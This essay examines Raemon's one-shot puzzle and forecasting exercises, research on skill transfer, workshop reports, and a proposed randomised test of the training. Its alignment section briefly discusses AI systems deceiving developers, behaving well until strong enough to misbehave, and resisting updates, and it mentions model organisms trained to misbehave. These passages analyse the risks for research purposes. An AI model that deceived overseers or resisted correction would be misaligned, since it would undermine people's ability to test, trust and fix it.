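A commenter on Raemon's post also thought that getting more tries mattered most, but added that the failures could count equally against pessimists, because people who reason badly about unfamiliar subjects should distrust arguments for doom as well as plans for avoiding it. Someone replied that the players had consistently favoured assumptions that allowed their plans to work, which is a reason to demand more evidence for plans in particular. That reply is a fair reading of the nine forecasts, but Bob's experience supports the commenter. Bob ended up unsure whether to believe in long-term planning at all, and alarmed at how confidently people talk about events several steps ahead.

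Raemon conceded some confirmation bias in reading the results. They at first looked just like what Yudkowsky complains about, and Raemon saw only later that they should also make people pessimistic about theoretical work that tries to solve the hard problem in one go. Raemon came to think that both lessons might be extremely urgent, and was frustrated with people who accepted only one.

Raemon agreed with Vaintrob that the plans that eventually work won't be end-to-end plans, but still thought it essential to make end-to-end plans. Raemon would plan the current round of acting and learning in detail, then describe as concretely as possible what would follow if nothing changed, while expecting that something would change. Raemon thought that people who never picture how the pieces fit together are likely to waste effort in predictable ways. Vaintrob replied that they largely agreed.

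Their remaining disagreement depends partly on how many tries are available. Another commenter said that anyone whose problem requires a complete plan to work the first time should find a different problem, and someone replied that there may not be an easier one. In *Baba Is You*, a second try is useful because the level stays the same and failing does no harm. In alignment, the extra tries would have to be made on weaker AI systems, and they would help only if those systems were similar enough to the dangerous ones.

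### Whether weaker AI systems provide extra tries

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the pessimistic case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One reader divided the case into three reasons for expecting disaster, any of which would be enough: no adequate plan exists; even with a good plan, careful people would fail on the first critical try; and people will not be careful, because they will race each other and skip tests. The second reason is the closest to the puzzle exercise. The reader compared it to a rocket engine that works on paper and passes its component tests but will almost certainly explode in its first full-scale test.

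Critics of the book often accept that the danger is real. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls an AI takeover plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's argument that it is more than 98% likely. A Lawfare review found the book's central thesis unproven because nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Any extra tries would have to happen before that system is built.

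Two older objections address those tries more directly, and a comment on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes both. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky often blurs the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they cannot learn anything about it from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expected them to learn a lot. Carlsmith also separates these claims, and someone can easily accept the first and reject the second. Sam Marks, replying to Christiano, gave an example of how people might learn. AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch the problem and improve their methods.

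Yudkowsky's essay also argues against the hope that developers can correct a system after launching it. Engineers can send software updates to a space probe, but good engineers still treat the probe as out of reach. *Irretrievability* suggests that very few missions would succeed if the people running them thought otherwise. Updates can fix only faults that leave the antenna working, and a capable AI system might also resist being updated. This is a good argument against relying on later corrections, but a weaker one against learning from earlier systems, which developers can still switch off and replace.

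A success on a weaker system is stronger evidence if a bad method would probably have failed there. Suppose a developer thinks a training method has a 50% chance of working on much stronger systems, and that methods that would work there pass tests on weak systems 95% of the time. If methods that would fail on the stronger systems pass those tests only 20% of the time, a pass raises the developer's confidence to 83%. If they pass 80% of the time, it rises only to 54%. Marks's example is closer to the first case, because clumsy deception would show up in the tests. Yudkowsky's position is closer to the second, because a system may behave well until it is strong enough to get away with behaving badly.

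Raemon wants engineers to build tests that resemble the final problem more and more closely. He counts work on "model organisms", AI models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, as an attempt at this. Since the researchers know that such a model is bad, they can measure how often it passes a test anyway and so estimate the figure that was 20% or 80% in the example. The estimate covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that people already know how to produce, whereas Bob's errors were of kinds he had not thought of.

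## Whether skills from games carry over to research

Transfer means using a skill learned in one task on another. Near transfer is to similar tasks, such as other puzzle games, and far transfer is to very different ones, such as alignment research. People have asked Raemon whether getting good at predicting strategy games makes someone good at life. Raemon says it does not do so automatically. Raemon cites psychologists' century of failed attempts to produce broad transfer as a warning, even if some of those attempts were badly designed.

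Raemon claims only that a few habits might carry over, such as predicting what will happen before acting, working out which unknowns matter, and comparing options in numbers. The player has to practise them in several very different games and puzzles, then use them straight away on real decisions. After the forecasting exercise, for instance, players think of two incompatible ways to spend their coming week and make predictions that would help them choose.

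Raemon later compared these habits to arithmetic. Learning arithmetic probably doesn't make people better at unrelated skills, but they can use it wherever a problem involves quantities, provided they notice that it does, which takes separate practice. In a dialogue with another LessWrong user (Bird Concept and Raemon, 2023, *Feedback-loops, Deliberate Practice, and Transfer Learning*), Raemon said that skills transfer only if learners observe their own thinking accurately, break a large skill into parts, find a way to train each part, and recognise which parts a new field calls for.

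Raemon's example of a skill needed in several settings is coping with having too much to keep track of. Raemon first noticed this problem while reading machine-learning papers, then again in physics puzzles and teaching. Someone who practises only at a desk may learn to write everything down, which would look suspicious at a dinner where several guests are secretly angry with each other. They might instead doodle on a napkin, with one squiggle for each person. Raemon expects people who practise in several settings, and pay attention to how those settings differ, to cope better than average in a new one.

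### Guessing what the designer did

A commenter on the *“Fractal Strategy” workshop report* argued that one-shot play is a particularly poor source of such skills. The commenter pointed out that a designer had chosen the numbers participants tried to estimate in *Luck Be a Landlord*, partly by asking what would be fun and partly by copying similar games. Until players have seen most of the cards, they may estimate better by thinking about designers than by studying the game. Book games, in which the player picks an option and reads what happens next, are an extreme case, because knowing how stories usually go is more useful than a careful model of the fictional world.

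Rules of thumb about designers had helped the commenter guess which strategies would work in many games. For example, designers tend to overvalue critical hits, because they are flashy, and undervalue healing. The commenter would expect whoever knew the most rules like these to win a tournament of first attempts at *Luck Be a Landlord*, but such rules are of little use outside games.

Raemon agreed that many of the skills were specific to game design, but thought that trying to win the first time also exercises skills that ordinary play does not. People usually play once or twice to get a feel for a game, and by the time they ask how it really works, they have seen roughly what it contains. A one-shot player has to spell out assumptions and guess what might be missing. The commenter replied that this was the problem, because a first-time player has to infer from the designer's habits what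 people can learn by observation on later plays, so skills from one-shot play should transfer less than skills from repeated play.

The commenter judged an estimate by how close it came to the true value, while Raemon judged it by whether it led to a better choice. By Raemon's standard, two wildly wrong estimates could count as a success if they put the options in the right order. Raemon cared even more about learning something useful about one's own thinking. The commenter accepted that some general skills might carry over, such as noticing what one doesn't know and testing a hypothesis, but still recommended games that depend less on guessing what the designer intended. Raemon suggested multiplayer games in which all the information is known, and the commenter replied that any game with fully known rules would do, as long as players read them.

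The commenter also expected variety to help only a little, because the same rules of thumb about designers work in many genres. This is a serious problem for Raemon, who relies heavily on variety. A player could improve over ten unfamiliar games just by learning about designers, and their scores would match those of someone who was learning to reason. Giving players the full rules would fix this, but it would also remove the unknown rules that the forecasting exercise asks them to predict. Physics puzzles are a better check because physics determines the answer, even though a person chose the question. Raemon does mix games with other puzzles and real work, and the commenter agreed that the real work presumably helps.

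### Practising the work itself

The commenter on *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* who had brought up Faraday also objected more broadly that most people they had seen practising with quick feedback had chosen trivial problems, such as simple video games or scientific questions that someone had already solved. The commenter doubted that this was a coincidence, and guessed that the practice mostly transfers to other trivial problems, where people already know the solution or at least how to look for one. Raemon replied that hardly anyone seemed to have practised on solved problems in the way the essay proposed, which left both of them with little evidence.

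Another reader asked why people shouldn't just practise whatever they want to be good at. Someone who wants to solve puzzle games, the reader argued, would surely improve more efficiently by solving puzzle games than physics problems. The reader couldn't think of anyone who had become the best in their field by first learning very general skills. The reader also asked how anyone would find out whether the training had worked in the fields it was meant for, since those fields have bad feedback. Someone answered that general skills are more worth learning for people who want to understand many fields. Raemon added that weak transfer between fairly similar fields would be enough, since the aim was research taste in unfamiliar technical subjects.

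Whether games are better practice than work itself depends on how much skill transfers and how much faster games give feedback. Suppose someone can grade a hundred predictions from an evening's game but only ten from a month at work. The evening teaches them more about their work than the month does if each game prediction teaches them more than a tenth as much as a work prediction. This threshold is easy to meet if some skill transfers, but if none does, making more game predictions won't help.

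In a later discussion, someone who agreed with much of Raemon's case compared separate thinking practice to lifting weights. They preferred to stay strong by doing things that require strength, which also trains the right muscles, and they found plenty of chances to reflect on their thinking in ordinary work. They made an exception for people whose work gives poor feedback. That includes alignment researchers, so the objection applies less to them than to most people.

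### What psychologists have found

Bird Concept and Raemon discussed two discouraging interviews from the *80,000 Hours* podcast. In one, the economist Bryan Caplan said that educational psychologists had studied transfer for about a hundred years and become extremely pessimistic, although many had hoped to find it. Edward Thorndike, for example, tested the old belief that learning Latin strengthens the mind in general and found that it did not. Raemon called this history intimidating, but had never expected Latin to help with mathematics.

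The experiments that Caplan found most telling bear more directly on Raemon's method. Researchers teach people something, then give them a second problem where it would help. Most people don't use what they learned, but they do much better when the researchers tell them to, so they can understand the connection and just don't think of it. A workshop where participants go from a game to their own plans provides this kind of prompt, but afterwards they have to remember without one.

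Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, was a little more hopeful in the other interview, describing transfer from calibration training as modest but not zero. Someone well calibrated about poker hands may not be about the weather or interest rates, so people should train on questions close to the ones they care about. Tetlock expected more transfer when people understand what calibration is and how the scoring works. Raemon was also unsure how far calibration carries over, and recommended practising on the sorts of plans one actually makes.

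Large reviews of game training support doubts that skills from games carry over to other work. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?*, found an average gain of 0.34 standard deviations in these skills among children who learned chess. But almost none of the studies compared chess with another new and interesting activity, so excitement or extra attention might explain the gain. Sala and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined earlier meta-analyses of several kinds of training. They found that far transfer, meaning improvement in skills unlike those trained, shrank to about zero after they allowed for placebo effects and unpublished results.

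Results for action video games are somewhat better. Bediou and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-analysis of action video game impact on perceptual, attentional, and cognitive skills*, found that habitual players did 0.55 standard deviations better than non-players on cognitive tests. In experiments that assigned people to play, the advantage was 0.34, so part of the habitual players' advantage may come from who chooses to play. None of this research closely resembles one-shot play. Participants usually practised one kind of game, often a fast one, for many hours without writing down predictions or applying anything to their own decisions. Researchers measured abilities such as attention and memory instead of the quality of plans.

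The most favourable evidence comes from games that teach people about particular biases. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge and colleagues had people play a computer game or watch a training video in a single session. The games explained biases such as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs, and gave players practice and personal feedback. The games reduced each of the six biases tested by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% when measured at least two months later. The videos produced reductions of at least 19% both times.

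Sellier and colleagues (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, then tested 290 graduate students on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Some took the training before the case and others after it, depending on the course timetable, and nobody told them the two were connected. Those who had already trained were less likely to choose the inferior option that fitted the initial hypothesis. This answers part of Caplan's worry, since the students applied the lesson without a reminder. But the training game explicitly taught them about the bias that the case measured. Strategy games don't do that, so the result better supports explaining a habit and then practising it than leaving players to pick it up themselves.

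A meta-analysis by Keith and Frese (2008) gives some reason to doubt that players should plan without touching anything. It covered 2,183 people learning software or programming. Those encouraged to make mistakes and reflect on them did 0.44 standard deviations better than those steered away from mistakes, and 0.80 better on tasks that required them to adapt what they had learned. The advantage appeared only when people could clearly see that they had made an error. Raemon's exercises provide that feedback, but a player who makes one plan in two hours has far fewer errors to learn from than one who experiments freely. However, the tasks in the meta-analysis resembled the training much more than research resembles a game.

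### What players and participants noticed

One commenter on *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* tried the approach on *Snakebird*, a puzzle game they had finished years earlier except for its bonus levels. At first they planned every move in advance. In two hours they noticed several things about their thinking, including what it feels like to be overloaded and about to quit. They then played for roughly ten more hours, mostly for fun and not always with a complete plan. Early on, the bonus levels still seemed impossible. After level 30 of 40, they tried again and beat all six bonus levels in about three days.

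That improvement was measured, but only within a single game, and ordinary play might have produced it too. The same player later got stuck about halfway through *Baba Is You* and found that the techniques from *Snakebird* "only partly transferred". They often couldn't explain how they had seen a solution, so any general principle they extracted felt false. Their most useful discovery, which was specific to the new game, was that they had been starting levels with moves that seemed compulsory but were wrong. Once they noticed this, they solved about five more puzzles.

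The player also tested *Snakebird* on three other people. The best by far was someone who enjoyed doing mathematics in their head but had played few puzzle games. This person learned the rules faster, lasted longer, and was much more likely to solve a level on the first try, even after skipping ahead twenty levels. Skill may have carried over from mathematics to the game, but another reader pointed out that general intelligence could explain both the interest in mathematics and the success at *Snakebird*. Three people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

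Raemon had a more discouraging experience with *Downwell*, a fast game about falling down a well full of monsters. *Raemon’s Deliberate (“Purposeful?”) Practice Club* (2023) describes a month of trying hard to improve. Raemon watched recordings in slow motion, noted the cause of each injury, studied expert players, and practised separate parts of the game. This produced many small insights and what felt like new skills, but Raemon still took about as much damage as before on the way to level four. Tiredness may have hidden a small gain, and reflexes matter much more in *Downwell* than in a turn-based game. Still, Raemon felt several skills improving while the score barely moved, and researchers have no such score to check their own sense of progress against.

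There is reason for caution about the workshop results, which are almost entirely participants' own judgements. Two of the nine people at the four-day workshop in 2024 dropped out. Participants gave it an average rating of 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant about the same as what they would otherwise have been doing. On average they would have paid about $800. But according to the workshop report, nobody made a major change to a long-term plan, which Raemon thought may have been too much to expect from one workshop. When Raemon applied the same techniques alone, it took about three weeks to change plans significantly.

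A research lead at Timaeus, an AI safety research group, gave a more detailed account of a shorter workshop that October in *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop* (2024). The participant valued the workshop at between $1,000 and $10,000, and guessed that using its methods in the weeks afterward had already saved, in expectation, some days of work over the next few months. They noticed that in all three of their *Baba* levels they had dismissed possibilities too quickly because they were sure the world worked a certain way. They found this pattern only by logging their thoughts and reviewing the log later, and they expected it to show up elsewhere. Catching the same mistake in research would be the kind of transfer Raemon hopes for, but the account gives no example of this.

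A commenter asked how the participant knew that any of this was useful. The commenter argued that deliberate practice works best when it closely resembles the real task, and that planning in *Baba Is You* may not resemble planning at work. The commenter said it would be more convincing if the tools helped people make progress on large problems they had long been stuck on. The participant agreed that the benefit was hard to measure.

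Raemon answered with personal results. After about six months of dedicated practice, Raemon almost never felt stuck on problems that looked impossible, but counted this as weak evidence because people can easily be wrong about whether their approach is good. Raemon also stopped several times a day to ask whether the current task addressed the most important part of the problem, and often found that another task would be better. Colleagues at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, said that some of Raemon's prompts had helped them get unstuck.

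One of these reports includes a forecast Raemon had made six months earlier, which gave only a 10% chance that Raemon would still be advising colleagues to make several plans and choose the best in the week the forecast came due. Raemon did so more than once that week. The habit had therefore lasted at work without a workshop to prompt it, which is more than Caplan's experiments would lead one to expect, though Raemon had invented the method and was more likely than most to remember it. The forecast doesn't show that the colleagues' plans improved. Raemon also set a goal of doubling Lightcone's productivity within twelve months, in a way obvious to outsiders, and offered to bet on it. Meeting that goal would be more informative, but Raemon also meant to use AI automation, so it would be hard to tell how much the thinking practice had contributed.

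### Shuffling the order of the problems

*Feedbackloop-first Rationality* had already proposed a much better test. A large group would work through problems from several fields in random order. The problems would be as different from each other as possible, each taking between a couple of hours and a couple of days. Participants would predict whether their current approach would work, and after each problem they would try to draw general lessons about how to think. If the training transfers, people who meet a given problem late in the programme should do better on it than people who meet it early.

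The random order matters because some problems are harder than others. If everyone did physics first and a strategy game last, a better result on the game might only mean that the game was easier. Shuffling the order lets the organisers compare people on the same problem. Raemon also wanted a control group that did not take the programme, and perhaps an intelligence test before and after it. Once the programme was running, other instructors could add a technique and see whether their students beat the usual results.

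Dropouts could still distort the comparison. Suppose half the participants solve 30% of problems and the other half solve 10%, for an average of 20%. If the weaker half leave partway through, the average rises to 30% even though nobody has learned anything. The organisers would have to keep testing people who wanted to quit, or at least compare only people who finished.

The test also needs many more people than any of the workshops had. Suppose 20% of people solve a problem when it comes first, and training raises this to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is roughly

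$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.2\times0.8+0.4\times0.6)}{(0.4-0.2)^2} \approx 80.$$

That makes about 160 people in total to detect a very large effect. If training raised the success rate only to 30%, each group would need about 290. Organisers could manage with fewer people by giving each person several problems, or by scoring partial progress instead of just success and failure. But 160 people each spending three months on the programme full-time would take forty person-years.

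A set of three two-hour games would take far less time, under a thousand hours for the same number of people. But it would show only whether playing some games helps with others, and players could improve just by learning how game designers think. Even the full version would use problems with clear answers, so it would not answer the reader who asked how anyone could check the benefits in a field with bad feedback. Still, improvement across several unrelated fields would make a benefit in research more plausible.

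Raemon did not run the full version. The Lightcone team wanted to concentrate on LessWrong after a year and a half on separate projects, Raemon had no co-founder for the training project, and most of the people Raemon wanted to test couldn't commit full-time. Raemon instead planned a practice club, whose members would work on a skill of their choice for half an hour about every other day and meet weekly to compare notes. Raemon expected that in a club it would take too long to tell whether people were really improving.
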